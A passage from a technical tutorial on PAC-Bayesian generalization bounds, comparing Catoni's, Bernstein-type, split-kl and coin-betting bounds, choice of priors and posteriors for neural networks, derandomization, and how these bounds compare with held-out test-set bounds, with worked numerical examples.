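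R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + ((−ln(1 − γ) − γ)/γ) s(Q) + c/γ,

where the user fixes γ between 0 and 1 in advance or pays for a grid. The loss may be negative, with no lower limit. The drawback is that s is large whenever the loss is far from zero, even if it barely varies. Subtracting a constant chosen beforehand helps. In the example with mean 0.3, subtracting 0.3 from the loss lowers the certificate from 0.350 to 0.312.

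**Split-kl.** *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (Wu and Seldin, 2022) splits a three-valued loss into two binary variables and applies the kl bound to each. In the abstention example, the loss is 0.3 times the indicator that the filter didn't decide correctly, plus 0.7 times the indicator that it made a mistake. The kl bound is nearly as tight as possible for binary variables, and the only extra looseness comes from a union bound over the two. Seldin's textbook extends the method to losses with K + 1 values, which adds a ln K term, and to continuous losses, where the gain depends on how well the user places the dividing points.

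*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (Jang, Jun and colleagues, 2023) derives a bound from a game in which a gambler bets against a claimed mean μ of the loss. The gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes the same fraction on every example, so that each loss X multiplies the money by 1 + λ(X − μ). If μ is the true mean, the expected fortune stays at 1, so a large fortune is improbable by Markov's inequality. The bound therefore rules out any μ against which the best λ would have made the gambler rich. Choosing λ after seeing the data adds a logarithmic term, which is 4.0 at n = 1000, close to the kl bound's 3.8. But the bound adapts to the whole distribution of the loss, and it holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, so a user can keep collecting data and stop at any time.

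The table applies each bound to the best of 1,100 equally weighted predictors, with n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, so that c is again 0.01. Catoni's and the unexpected Bernstein bound appear at their best parameters:

| Bound | Zero-one loss, 1% errors | Loss of 0.25 or 0.35 | Filter that may abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catoni's | 0.0311 | 0.367 | 0.357 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0495 | 0.332 | 0.334 |
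| Unexpected Bernstein | 0.0315 | 0.350 | 0.342 |
| Split-kl | 0.0311 | 0.334 | 0.319 |
| Coin betting | 0.0366 | 0.312 | 0.316 |

Coin betting gives the lowest certificate in both examples with more than two values or a narrow range, despite its extra logarithm. However, computing the bound for a posterior spread over several predictors requires solving a convex optimisation problem over the possible risks of all of them, and a continuous posterior also requires random sampling. Jang and colleagues also point out that no formula is known for the posterior that minimises the bound, whereas the Gibbs posterior minimises Catoni's.

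Wu and Seldin compared the other bounds on simulated losses of −1, 0 and 1 with n = 100. Empirical Bernstein was the loosest over most of the range. The kl bound was the tightest when no losses were 0, but became looser than other bounds as zeros became common. Split-kl stayed close to the tightest bound throughout, and for skewed distributions it was the tightest when about 60% of the losses were 0.

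### Differences between two classifiers

Comparing a classifier with a reference h* trained on other data can give low variance. The difference between their zero-one losses is 1 if only the new classifier errs, −1 if only h* errs, and 0 otherwise. Its average square is the fraction of examples on which exactly one of them errs, which can be tiny even when noisy labels give both classifiers high error rates.

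The user then bounds R(Q) by adding a bound on the expected difference to a bound on R(h*). Only the first includes the divergence, because h* is a single classifier fixed before the examples are drawn. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, h* errs on 20% of them, the new classifier errs on 19%, and exactly one of the two errs on 3%. Let c be 0.01 for the new classifier. Catoni's bound applied directly gives 0.249. The unexpected Bernstein bound limits the difference to 0.022, and the kl bound with δ = 0.025 limits R(h*) to 0.211, for a total of 0.233. With 1,000 examples and the same c, the limit on R(h*) rises to 0.236 and the total to 0.257, so the direct bound, still 0.249, is better.

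Mhammedi and colleagues saw a similar dependence on sample size when they applied this method to logistic regression on eight public datasets. The kl bound was tighter on the two smallest datasets, with 0.411 against 0.521 on one that had 244 examples. Their own bound was tighter on the other six, with 0.195 against 0.234 on the largest, which had 24,130 examples. But their bound also had the advantage of a prior learned from half of the data, while the kl bound used a fixed prior. When Wu and Seldin used learned priors for all the bounds they compared, the kl, unexpected Bernstein and split-kl bounds performed about equally well. They suspect that a learned prior makes the divergence so small that using differences in loss can tighten the bound only slightly. The method also requires the two classifiers to err on mostly the same examples. If they err equally often but on different examples,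 the difference in their losses averages zero but still has high variance.

### Why a zero-one loss has nothing to add

The variance of a single classifier's zero-one loss is R(1 − R), and its sample variance is nr(1 − r)/(n − 1), so for a given n the training error r determines the sample variance. An empirical Bernstein bound uses part of δ to estimate the variance, even though the mean already determines it.

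For zero-one loss, the other three bounds give formulas from earlier in the chain. The loss equals its own square, so s = r in the unexpected Bernstein bound, and substituting γ = 1 − e^(−β) turns it into the linear version of Catoni's bound. Split-kl becomes the kl bound because the loss is a single binary variable. In coin betting, the logarithm of the gambler's maximum wealth is n kl(r, μ).

A posterior spread over classifiers with very different risks is a partial exception, because coin betting averages the kl divergences of the individual classifiers and so avoids the Jensen step in Catoni's proof. For a posterior with half its weight on a classifier with no training errors and half on one with training error 0.4, this lowers the certificate from 0.260 to 0.250, with c = 0.01 in both cases. The gain comes from using each classifier's training error separately, not from a variance estimate.

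### Which bound to use

- For zero-one loss, use Catoni's bound with β fixed in advance, or the kl bound if the training error is hard to guess.
- For a loss that always stays within a known narrow interval, stretch the interval to [0, 1] and use Catoni's bound.
- For a loss with three or four values, use split-kl.
- For other losses between 0 and 1, compare the standard deviation expected from earlier data with √(r(1 − r)), the value for a coin. At r = 0.3 and c = 0.01, a coin's is 0.46, and even the empirical Bernstein bound beats Catoni's once the standard deviation is below about 0.29. Coin betting is usually worth the computation here, and the unexpected Bernstein bound with a constant subtracted is a simpler substitute.
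- For differences between classifiers, use split-kl or unexpected Bernstein, and only if the sample is large enough to pin down the risk of the reference.

The user must choose a bound before seeing the data, as with β. To compute two of these bounds and report the smaller, the user must use δ/2 in place of δ in each, which adds ln 2 ≈ 0.7 to KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ).

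## Choosing the prior and posterior and computing the number

To compute a certificate with Catoni's bound, the user takes seven steps:

1. Fix the prior P.
2. Fix β, or a grid of values with its penalty.
3. Train on the data.
4. Form the posterior Q.
5. Work out or estimate the average training error r(Q).
6. Compute KL(Q‖P).
7. Put the numbers into the formula.

Only steps 1 and 2 must be done before the user sees the examples used in the bound. After that, the user can restart training, discard posteriors and compare their certificates, because the theorem covers every posterior at once. The usual mistake is to go back to step 1 after seeing the examples, for instance to widen a prior that gave a large divergence. A sign of this mistake is a prior described as the one that "gave the best certificate" when the formula has no extra term to account for the choice.

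### The best posterior for a fixed β

For fixed β and δ, the certificate depends on Q only through nβr(Q) + KL(Q‖P), and it rises with that sum. The identity behind the change-of-measure lemma, with f = −nβr, gives

nβr(Q) + KL(Q‖P) = −ln P[e^(−nβr)] + KL(Q‖G),

where G is the distribution with

**dG/dP = e^(−nβr(h)) / P[e^(−nβr)].**

The first term on the right doesn't involve Q, and the second is zero only when Q = G. The Gibbs posterior G is therefore the unique minimiser, and its certificate needs no separate calculation of r(G) or the divergence:

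**R(G) ≤ (1 − (δ P[e^(−nβr)])^(1/n)) / (1 − e^(−β)).**

For any other posterior, nβr(Q) + KL(Q‖P) is larger by exactly KL(Q‖G), which is the price of using an approximation to G.

In physics, a state with energy E at temperature T has probability proportional to e^(−E/T). If we treat training mistakes as the energy, β is the inverse temperature, 1/T.

Suppose four spam filters with equal prior weight make 10, 11, 13 and 30 mistakes on 1,000 messages, and δ = 0.05. The middle columns give each filter's posterior weight:

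| β | 10 mistakes | 11 mistakes | 13 mistakes | 30 mistakes | Average mistakes | KL(G‖P) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.325 | 0.266 | 0.049 | 12.10 | 0.15 | 4.57% |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.000 | 10.36 | 0.67 | 2.20% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 10.01 | 1.35 | 5.33% |

At β = 1, putting all the weight on the best filter gives 2.26%, and keeping the prior as the posterior gives 2.98%.

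A common slip is to weight by e^(−βr(h)), leaving out n. The weights of the four filters then differ by at most 2%, so the posterior is almost the same as the prior. The certificate is still valid and the divergence is close to zero, but the average number of mistakes stays at about 16, where it was before training.

### Fit against divergence

At a fixed β, one training mistake counts as much as β units of KL(Q‖P), so removing a mistake improves the certificate only if doing so adds less than β to the divergence.

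Even with zero training error, the limit is at best 1 − e^(−c), so a good certificate also requires a small c. If the divergence equals n, then c is at least 1 and the limit is at least 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, which for two classes is worse than random guessing. A divergence of n ln 2 gives a limit of one half, plus a small amount for δ. Memorising the training data leads to this divergence in Seldin's example of predicting the parity of a student's birth date from their ID number. Under a uniform prior over all assignments of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers, the assignments that fit n different students have total prior probability 2^(−n).

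*Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) shows the trade-off on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The experiment trained the same network with four objectives, starting from a prior centred on random weights, and certified every result with the kl bound. The error rates are those of networks drawn at random from the posterior:

| Training objective | Training error | KL/n | Certificate | Test error |
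|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss plus a scaled-down divergence | 0.0235 | 0.6857 | 0.5516 | 0.0293 |
| Thiemann's bound | 0.0742 | 0.1856 | 0.3275 | 0.0732 |
| Rivasplata's bound | 0.0951 | 0.1383 | 0.3155 | 0.0921 |
| McAllester's bound | 0.1531 | 0.0810 | 0.3304 | 0.1411 |

The posterior with the lowest test error has the worst certificate. Compared with the best-certified posterior, it lowers the training error by 0.072 but raises KL/n by 0.547. That change lowers the bound only if β is above 7.6, while the odds rule gives best β values of 3.9 and 1.5 for these two certificates. A user who trains for accuracy alone and computes the bound afterwards will typically see the same pattern, with a tiny r(Q) and a KL divergence comparable to n.

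### Gaussian priors and posteriors

Sampling from the Gibbs posterior of a large network is hard, so users generally restrict Q to a simpler family. The usual choice is to give every weight an independent Gaussian distribution, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ under the prior, and μ and s under the posterior. The divergence is then a sum over the weights:

**KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σ [ (μ − μ₀)²/σ² + s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²) ].**

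In a network with a million weights, halving every posterior standard deviation relative to the prior's adds 318,000 to the divergence, even if the means stay the same. Making each one 1% smaller adds only 100. The posterior therefore has to stay nearly as wide as the prior for most weights, and the network has to predict well with that much random noise in its weights. According to Alquier, this is why stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, helped Dziugaite and Roy obtain their 2017 certificates. The method tends to find flat minima, where moving the weights barely changes the training error.

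Entering standard deviations where the formula needs variances makes the divergence too small and the certificate invalid. One test is to compute the divergence for a single weight whose posterior has the same mean as the prior and half its standard deviation. The correct value is 0.318, but this mistake gives 0.097.

The prior's mean should be the random starting point of training, since a network usually ends up closer to it than to zero. The best σ is hard to guess, but the user can list several values in advance and use an equal mixture of the corresponding priors. With seven values, the mixture's density is at least a seventh of each component's, so the divergence from the mixture exceeds the divergence from the best component by at most ln 7, or about 1.9. Settings that affect only the posterior, such as its learning rate, need no such correction. *Tighter risk certificates for neural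 networks* also tuned the prior's settings without this correction, but it points out that even 42 million combinations would have added only about 0.0006 to the complexity term.

### Learning the prior from part of the data

A learned prior can reduce the divergence much further. The user sets aside n₀ of the n examples, trains a network on them and centres the prior on the resulting weights. Given those n₀ examples, the prior is fixed, so the theorem applies to the remaining n − n₀. In the formula, n − n₀ replaces n, and r(Q) must be the error on the remaining examples alone.

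The posterior may still use all n examples, because the theorem covers every posterior that could be chosen after seeing the n − n₀ examples, and the other n₀ only help the user pick one. Alquier traces sample splitting to Seeger's 2002 work on Gaussian processes. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same strategy.

Using half of the examples for the prior doubles the weight of each unit of divergence in the bound. At the same training error, the split therefore lowers the bound only if it cuts KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) by more than half. On MNIST, with Rivasplata's bound as the objective, the split reduced KL/n from 0.1383 to 0.0010 and the certificate from 0.3155 to 0.0279. The network at the centre of the prior already had a test error of 0.0202, the same as random networks from the final posterior. The certificate therefore mostly reflects how well the prior's network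 does on examples that weren't used to train it.

*Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) compares using different shares of the data to learn the prior on six datasets, and concludes that the best share may depend on the dataset. It also reports promising results from holding back a small part of the prior's data to check the prior for overfitting.

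The typical mistake is to count the examples used to learn the prior in n or in r(Q). A reader can sometimes detect it by recomputing the certificate. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* reports an MNIST result with a learned prior, a training error of 0.0139 and a KL/n that rounds to zero. With the stated δ of 0.025 and 30,000 examples left for the bound, the kl bound can't be below about 0.0170, yet the published certificate is 0.0166. Perhaps the formula used all 60,000 examples, or the reported training error came from a different set. The discrepancy is small, but it would matter more with a larger KL divergence.

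Dziugaite and Roy showed how to use the same examples to choose the prior and compute the bound. The prior must be differentially private, meaning replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^η. In the version Alquier gives, η = 0.1 adds about 0.006 to the complexity term of the kl bound at n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05.

### Localised priors

The ideal prior would favour classifiers with low true risk. Catoni constructs such a prior by multiplying P(h) by exp(−nβR(h)) and rescaling. This localised prior doesn't depend on the sample, so the theorem still applies. It can't be computed because R is unknown, but Catoni shows how to use the data to bound the posterior's divergence from it.

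For the Gibbs posterior G at the same β, the divergence then disappears from the bound on the expected risk. If β is below ½,

E[R(G)] ≤ E[r(G)] / (1 − 2β).

At β = 0.1, the expected risk is at most 1.25 times the expected training error, no matter how many classifiers there are. The ordinary bound has a multiplier of only about 1.05, but it also includes a divergence term. Catoni expects localised bounds to be tighter only when the sample is large relative to the complexity of the model.

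Oneto, Ridella and Anguita, in *Tuning the Distribution Dependent Prior in the PAC-Bayes Framework*, work with a version for single samples that replaces the divergence with an explicit limit. In the notation used here, it is

nβ² + β√(2n ln(ξ/δ)),

where ξ is the sum that Maurer bounded. For n = 1000 and a total failure probability of 5%, the limit is about 22 at β = 0.1. At β = 1 it is over 1,100, which makes the certificate useless. Localisation in this form is therefore of little help at the values of β that suit low training errors. Oneto and colleagues sharpen the limit somewhat and show that a user can tune β over a grid at a small cost. Alquier knows of no application of Catoni's localisation technique to neural networks.

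The ordinary formula is not valid if r replaces R in the localised prior, because the prior then depends on the sample. A Gibbs posterior with low training error and a divergence of exactly zero indicates this mistake.

### Estimating r(Q) by sampling

For a finite set of classifiers, r(Q) is a weighted sum. For a Gaussian posterior over network weights, the user draws m networks from Q and averages their training errors. This average r̂ could be below r(Q) by chance, so the estimate needs its own failure probability δ′. With probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws,

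kl(r̂, r(Q)) ≤ ln(2/δ′)/m.

The largest r(Q) that satisfies this inequality goes into Catoni's formula, and the resulting certificate holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. With r̂ = 0.01, δ′ = 0.01, c = 0.01 and β = 1, the results are:

| Networks drawn | Upper limit on r(Q) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0239 | 0.0527 |
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 0.0369 |
| 150,000 | 0.0109 | 0.0327 |

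If r(Q) were known to be exactly 0.01, the certificate would be 0.0313. The MNIST experiments used 150,000 draws, which takes a lot of computation but no additional data.

Some users mistakenly plug in r̂ itself, or the training error of the network at the posterior mean. The second mistake is worse because that network usually makes fewer errors than networks sampled from the posterior. A certificate for a Gaussian posterior is suspect if it doesn't report m and δ′.

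### Training on one loss and certifying another

Gradient descent can't minimise the zero-one loss, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no predictions, so the gradient is usually zero. Training therefore uses a smooth surrogate, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the training objective is a PAC-Bayesian bound, the surrogate has to lie between 0 and 1. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* does this by raising any probability below 0.00001 to that value and dividing the loss by ln(100,000), or about 11.5.

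After training, the user computes r(Q) with the zero-one loss and certifies that, at no extra cost.

A certificate for the surrogate loss does not bound the error rate. The best-certified posterior with a random prior has a surrogate certificate of 0.2033 and a zero-one certificate of 0.3155. A misclassified image can have a rescaled loss as low as 0.06, since its correct label may still have a probability of nearly one half. Readers should therefore check which loss a certificate refers to, especially if the certificate is lower than the training error rate.

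### From the average classifier to a single one

The certificate applies to predictions made by drawing a new classifier from Q for every input. Few people deploy a network this way, and it usually reduces accuracy. In the MNIST experiment with Rivasplata's bound and a random prior, random draws had a test error of 9.2%, while the network at the posterior mean had 5.6%. Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, found on four image datasets that a network without randomness was almost always the most accurate. Some randomness often made the predicted probabilities more reliable but generally reduced accuracy.

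The theorem doesn't guarantee that the certificate holds for the mean network, even though that network probably has a lower error rate. There are several valid ways to certify a single predictor.

Catoni's Theorem 1.2.7 covers a single classifier drawn from Q and kept. With the Gibbs posterior, the bound is the same for every classifier, because nβr(h) + ln(dG/dP)(h) doesn't depend on h. At β = 1, the certificate is 2.20% whichever of the four spam filters the owner draws, even the one with 30 mistakes, whose training error is 3%. The owner would draw that filter about once in 700 million attempts, so a false certificate for it would barely affect the overall failure probability. The theorem doesn't cover drawing ten classifiers and keeping the best, unless the owner uses δ/10 for each.

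**A majority vote** weighted by Q has an error rate of at most 2R(Q). This follows from Markov's inequality, because when the vote is wrong on an input, at least half of the weight in Q is on classifiers that err there. A common mistake is to quote the certificate for an ensemble without doubling it. In the MNIST example, a vote among 100 draws had a test error of 5.7%, but the doubled certificate is 63%. Bounds that also use the variance of the classifiers' errors can be tighter when the classifiers err on different inputs.

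When the set of classifiers is countable, Q can put all its weight on the classifier that the user will deploy, so the bound applies directly to that classifier. For networks and other models with real-valued parameters, Catoni describes a prior that gives higher probability to numbers with short binary expansions. Under this prior, a parameter equal to 0.75 adds at most 5.4 units to the divergence, while one of similar size with six more binary digits adds about 12. The user has to round the parameters before computing the training error because the bound applies to the rounded model.

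**Bound the difference from the mean.** If the loss is convex in the weights, Jensen's inequality shows that the mean network's risk is at most R(Q), but this rarely applies to neural networks. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, drop the convexity assumption. Let w̄ be the mean of the posterior's weights. They start from the identity

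R(w̄) = r(w̄) + [R(Q) − r(Q)] + {[R(w̄) − R(Q)] − [r(w̄) − r(Q)]}.

A PAC-Bayesian bound limits the first bracket. The term in braces is what removing the randomness adds, and the smoothness of the loss and of the network limits it. This term shrinks to zero as n grows, unlike the residual term in one earlier method based on classification margins. However, the zero-one loss isn't smooth, so the result bounds a smooth loss instead of the error rate.

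If a classifier h errs on an input, then any other classifier either errs there too or disagrees with h. Catoni uses this to show that R(h) is at most R(Q) plus the average rate at which h disagrees with classifiers drawn from Q. Users can compute that rate if they know the distribution of inputs, which Catoni says is not so common.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify a simpler surrogate model and add an upper limit on how often it disagrees with the network they want to deploy. They estimate the disagreement from unlabelled examples that played no part in training. The network can have any architecture and any training procedure. Suppose the surrogate's certificate is 3.1%, and the two models disagree on 1% of 10,000 unlabelled messages. With a failure probability of 5% for this step, the binary kl limits the true rate of disagreement to 1.3%, so the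 deployed network's error rate is at most 4.4%. The method works well only if the surrogate is easy to certify and rarely disagrees with the network. If the user adjusts the surrogate to reduce disagreement on those same messages, the limit on disagreement also needs a union bound over the possible surrogates.

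## How close the bound comes to the best possible

Catoni's bound belongs to a large family of PAC-Bayesian bounds that follow from one theorem. For a given training error and divergence, no bound in this family is smaller than Catoni's at its best β. A simple test on held-out examples, which is outside the family, often gives a better guarantee.

### One theorem for every convex function

Germain and colleagues published the general theorem in 2009, and Bégin and colleagues refined it in 2016. The user chooses a convex function Δ(q, p) of a training error q and a true risk p before seeing the data. (Δ must also be lower semicontinuous, a technical condition.) With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

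**Δ(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(I_Δ(n)/δ))/n,**

where I_Δ(n) is the largest value, over all true risks p between 0 and 1, of

Σ C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) exp(nΔ(k/n, p)), for k from 0 to n.

This sum is the exponential moment of nΔ for a classifier with true risk p. The certificate is the largest p that satisfies the inequality. A function that rises steeply as p moves away from the training error excludes more values of p, but it usually has a larger I_Δ(n). Four choices lead to familiar bounds:

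| Δ(q, p) | ln I_Δ(n) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| β(p − q) | at most nβ²/8 | Hoeffding-type bound |
| 2(p − q)² | at most ln(2√n) | McAllester's bound |
| βΦ_β(p) − βq | 0 | Catoni's bound |
| kl(q, p) | 3.7 at n = 1000 | kl bound |

### No convex function beats the best β on fixed data

Foong and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that, for a fixed training error q and a fixed divergence, no choice of Δ gives a smaller certificate than Catoni's bound with the best β. (If q = 0, this holds in the limit of large β.) By the duality with the binary kl, the smallest possible certificate is the largest p with kl(q, p) ≤ c, where c contains ln(1/δ) but no extra logarithm.

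The proof rests on a fact from convex analysis: a convex function is the upper envelope of the planes that lie below it. Take any plane with aq + bp − d ≤ Δ(q, p) everywhere. For given slopes a and b, the smallest d that works is Δ*(a, b), the convex conjugate of Δ. Replacing Δ by the plane can only lower the exponential moment, and the moment of a plane is easy to compute for a binomial number of mistakes:

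(1/n) ln I_Δ(n) ≥ bp − d + ln(1 − p + pe^a).

Subtracting this from the height of the plane at (q, p) removes b and d:

(aq + bp − d) − (1/n) ln I_Δ(n) ≤ aq − ln(1 − p + pe^a) ≤ kl(q, p).

With a = −β, the middle expression is Catoni's own function, and its maximum over all a is kl(q, p). Since the inequality holds for every plane below Δ, it holds for Δ itself:

**Δ(q, p) − (1/n) ln I_Δ(n) ≤ kl(q, p).**

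Any p with kl(q, p) ≤ c therefore also satisfies the inequality for Δ, so the certificate from Δ is at least the largest such p.

Foong and colleagues checked the theorem numerically by representing Δ with a small convex neural network and training it to minimise the certificate. With 30 examples, δ = 0.1, a training error of 2% and a divergence of 1, the certificate approached the best Catoni value from above. The learned functions sometimes looked quite different from Catoni's, so his function isn't the only optimal one.

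In the running comparison, with r = c = 0.01 and 1,000 examples, the floor is 0.0311. Fixing β = 1 gives 0.0313, so no other Δ could improve on that by more than 0.0002.

### Why one fixed β can still lose

Since the training error and the divergence vary from sample to sample, a β fixed in advance can be worse on average than some other fixed Δ. Suppose an owner with 1,000 messages and δ = 0.05 expects a divergence of 50, and thinks a training error of 1% and one of 40% equally likely:

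| Choice made in advance | r = 0.01 | r = 0.40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single β (0.89) | 0.1018 | 0.5696 | 0.3357 |
| kl bound | 0.0851 | 0.5678 | 0.3264 |
| Better of β = 2.17 and β = 0.656 | 0.0820 | 0.5633 | 0.3227 |
| Floor from Theorem 4 | 0.0813 | 0.5623 | 0.3218 |

Even with its extra logarithm, the kl bound is tighter here than Catoni's bound with any single β. A grid of two β values gives a still tighter bound, which is also a case of the general theorem. The larger of two Catoni functions is convex and has an exponential moment of at most 2, so using both adds ln 2 to the divergence. The binary kl is the maximum of the Catoni functions over all values of β, and using it adds ln 40.3 at n = 1000.

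Foong and colleagues' own counterexample doesn't quite work. It has 30 examples and δ = 0.1, and the pair of training error and divergence is either (30%, 1) or (40%, 50), with equal probability. The kl bound averages 0.789, and Catoni's bound with the best single β averages 0.823. But the second average includes a certificate of 1.03, and a user would replace any certificate above 1 by 1. With that change, Catoni's bound with the best single β averages 0.766, below the kl bound's average. A worked example in their appendix has the same problem. Their conclusion is still correct, as the spam-filter example shows.

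They also show that, for random data and any Δ fixed in advance, the expected certificate is at least the expected value of the floor. If a user's valid certificates are close to the floor on average, a different Δ would therefore gain almost nothing.

### Can the logarithm go?

The lower limit is the kl bound without its extra logarithm. It is still only a conjecture that this smaller bound holds for posteriors that are spread out and depend on the data. Langford raised the question in a 2002 doctoral thesis. Maurer also asked why the logarithm was needed and whether it could be removed, but had no answer.

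The bound without the logarithm is known to hold in several special cases. If Q is fixed before the draw, its average losses on the examples are independent variables between 0 and 1, so the classical Chernoff inequality applies. If Q puts all its weight on one classifier from a countable set, the union bound is enough. Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, also remove the logarithm for single classifiers from a finite set with a uniform prior. They use the data processing inequality, by which passing two distributions through the same channel can't make them easier to tell apart. The union bound already covers that case, and their result doesn't address the question for spread posteriors.

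The logarithm also disappears from bounds on the expected risk. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (Hellström and Guedj, 2023) proves that for losses between 0 and 1, the best Δ in such a bound is the binary kl with no extra term. The average training error and average divergence are fixed numbers, so β can be tuned to them without a penalty. For other kinds of loss, the best Δ is the Cramér function, which describes how fast the probability of a large deviation falls as the sample grows. For a Gaussian loss with variance σ², it is (q − p)²/(2σ²). The paper also shows that the same functions are optimal up to a logarithmic term in bounds that hold with high probability.

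The remaining case is a spread posterior that depends on the data. Seldin notes that the direct proof of the logarithm-free inequality for one fixed classifier can't be combined with the PAC-Bayesian argument. To see why, suppose there is an enormous set of possible inputs, and each classifier in the prior errs on a randomly chosen half of them. On any sample of n = 1,000 distinct inputs, the mistakes of a classifier drawn from this prior behave like fair coin tosses. If kl(r(h), R(h)) is counted as zero when the training error is at or above the true risk, then for each fixed classifier exp(n kl) reaches 10 on at most a tenth of samples. But its average over the prior is about 21 on every sample, because some classifiers always have a training error far below their true risk.

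By the change-of-measure lemma, some posterior Q then violates

Q[kl(r, R)] ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n

on every sample when δ = 0.1. A logarithm-free bound on the average of the individual divergences is therefore false. The conjectured bound concerns kl(r(Q), R(Q)), the divergence between the averages, which Jensen's inequality makes smaller. In this example it holds on every sample, because moving the average training error from ½ to r(Q) requires a KL(Q‖P) of at least n kl(r(Q), ½). A proof of the conjecture would have to exploit the gap in Jensen's inequality, whereas the standard proof bounds the average of the individual divergences first. Maurer reached a similar verdict: eliminating the term would "have to follow a completely different path".

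The same example limits how much one can improve the coin-betting bound of Jang and colleagues, which for zero-one loss controls the average of the individual divergences. Their bound has a term of about ln √(πn), and any method that bounds this average for every posterior needs a term that grows with n.

Numerical evidence on the conjecture is mixed. The conjecture would be true if, for every distribution of datasets, some fixed Δ reached the expected floor, because the floor would then equal a valid certificate with probability 1. Foong and colleagues trained convex networks that came very close to the floor in simple cases with two possible datasets. In two cases with three datasets, training became unstable during runs of about 25 hours. They list several possible causes, including a badly chosen learning rate and the possibility that no such Δ exists.

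No proof or refutation seems to have appeared by early 2026. Seldin's 2025 textbook keeps the ln(2√n) term in its PAC-Bayesian theorem, and *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) still relies on Maurer's constant.

Whether the logarithm can be removed matters most for small samples. At n = 30 it is 2.0, close to the 2.3 that ln(1/δ) contributes when δ = 0.1. With a training error of 30% and a divergence of 1, removing the 2.0 would lower the certificate from 0.595 to 0.532.

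Replacing the KL divergence with another divergence takes a bound outside the family that Theorem 4 covers. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues, 2024) uses a divergence that is at most of the order of √(KL × TV), up to logarithms, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Suppose Q moves 1% of its weight to a region with prior probability e^(−1000). The KL divergence is then about 10, but the total variation is 0.01. The new divergence is much smaller than KL in such cases, but the constants in the bound are large. At n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the terms of the main bound that don't involve the divergence add up to 0.148. Kuzborskij and colleagues describe the result as a first step towards finding the best possible rates, and their bounds still contain logarithms of n.

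### Against a held-out test

The usual alternative to a PAC-Bayesian bound is to withhold m examples from training and count the classifier's mistakes on them. For a classifier with true risk p, the number of mistakes has a binomial distribution. If the classifier makes k mistakes, the exact upper bound on its risk, called the binomial tail bound, is the largest p for which k or fewer mistakes have probability at least δ. No test-set bound for zero-one loss is tighter. The simpler Chernoff bound is the largest p with kl(k/m, p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m.

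For a single classifier fixed in advance, β can be tuned without loosening the bound, and Catoni's bound with the best β is the same as the Chernoff bound.

| Test result | δ | Binomial tail | Chernoff, or Catoni's at the best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mistakes in 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| 10 mistakes in 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.0169 | 0.0198 |
| 200 mistakes in 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.222 | 0.232 |
| 0 mistakes in 18 | 0.1 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
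| 1 mistake in 18 | 0.1 | 0.199 | 0.244 |

With no mistakes, both methods give 1 − δ^(1/m), because Markov's inequality is exact in that case. When there are mistakes, Markov's inequality makes Catoni's certificate too cautious. For example, a classifier with true risk 0.0198 makes 10 or fewer mistakes on 1,000 examples with probability about 1.2%, although the user accepted a 5% chance of error.

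Choosing another Δ can't close this gap. When the posterior equals the prior, the floor from Theorem 4 is the Chernoff bound, so no bound from the general theorem can match the binomial tail. Foong and colleagues leave it as an open problem whether some other PAC-Bayesian bound reduces to the binomial tail in this case.

### An experiment with 30 examples

Foong and colleagues compared the methods in 2021 on small synthetic problems, where withholding data leaves few examples for training. Each task was to classify points on a line into two classes of roughly equal size, with 30 labelled examples and δ = 0.1. To see how tight each PAC-Bayesian bound could be in principle, they trained a separate learner for each one on 80,000 tasks. Each learner was a neural network that turned a dataset into a prior and a posterior, and it was trained to minimise the average certificate. The learner for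 the test-set bounds was trained to minimise the error on held-out examples. They then measured the average certificates on 1,024 new tasks, using between 0 and 80% of the examples to choose the prior for the PAC-Bayesian bounds or to train the classifier for the test-set bounds.

Catoni's bound, a learned convex Δ and the conjectured bound gave almost identical certificates, so one fixed β was close to optimal for these tasks. The kl bound was the loosest of the PAC-Bayesian bounds, as expected given that it had no parameter to adapt to the tasks. Tuning β on thousands of similar problems gave Catoni's bound an advantage that few users would have.

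With 12 of the 30 examples used for the prior, Catoni's bound was tighter than the Chernoff test-set bound at any train/test split. The binomial tail bound, with 12 examples for training and 18 for testing, was the tightest of all. But the classifiers trained at that split had roughly twice the actual error rate of the PAC-Bayesian learner, whose posterior could use all 30 examples.

The tasks were one-dimensional and the posteriors Gaussian, so the ranking may not carry over to realistic problems. But Foong and colleagues also cite Langford, who found that test-set bounds outperformed PAC-Bayesian ones on datasets of about 145 examples, and Dziugaite and colleagues, who stated that a test set would give tighter bounds for neural networks.

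### When to hold data out

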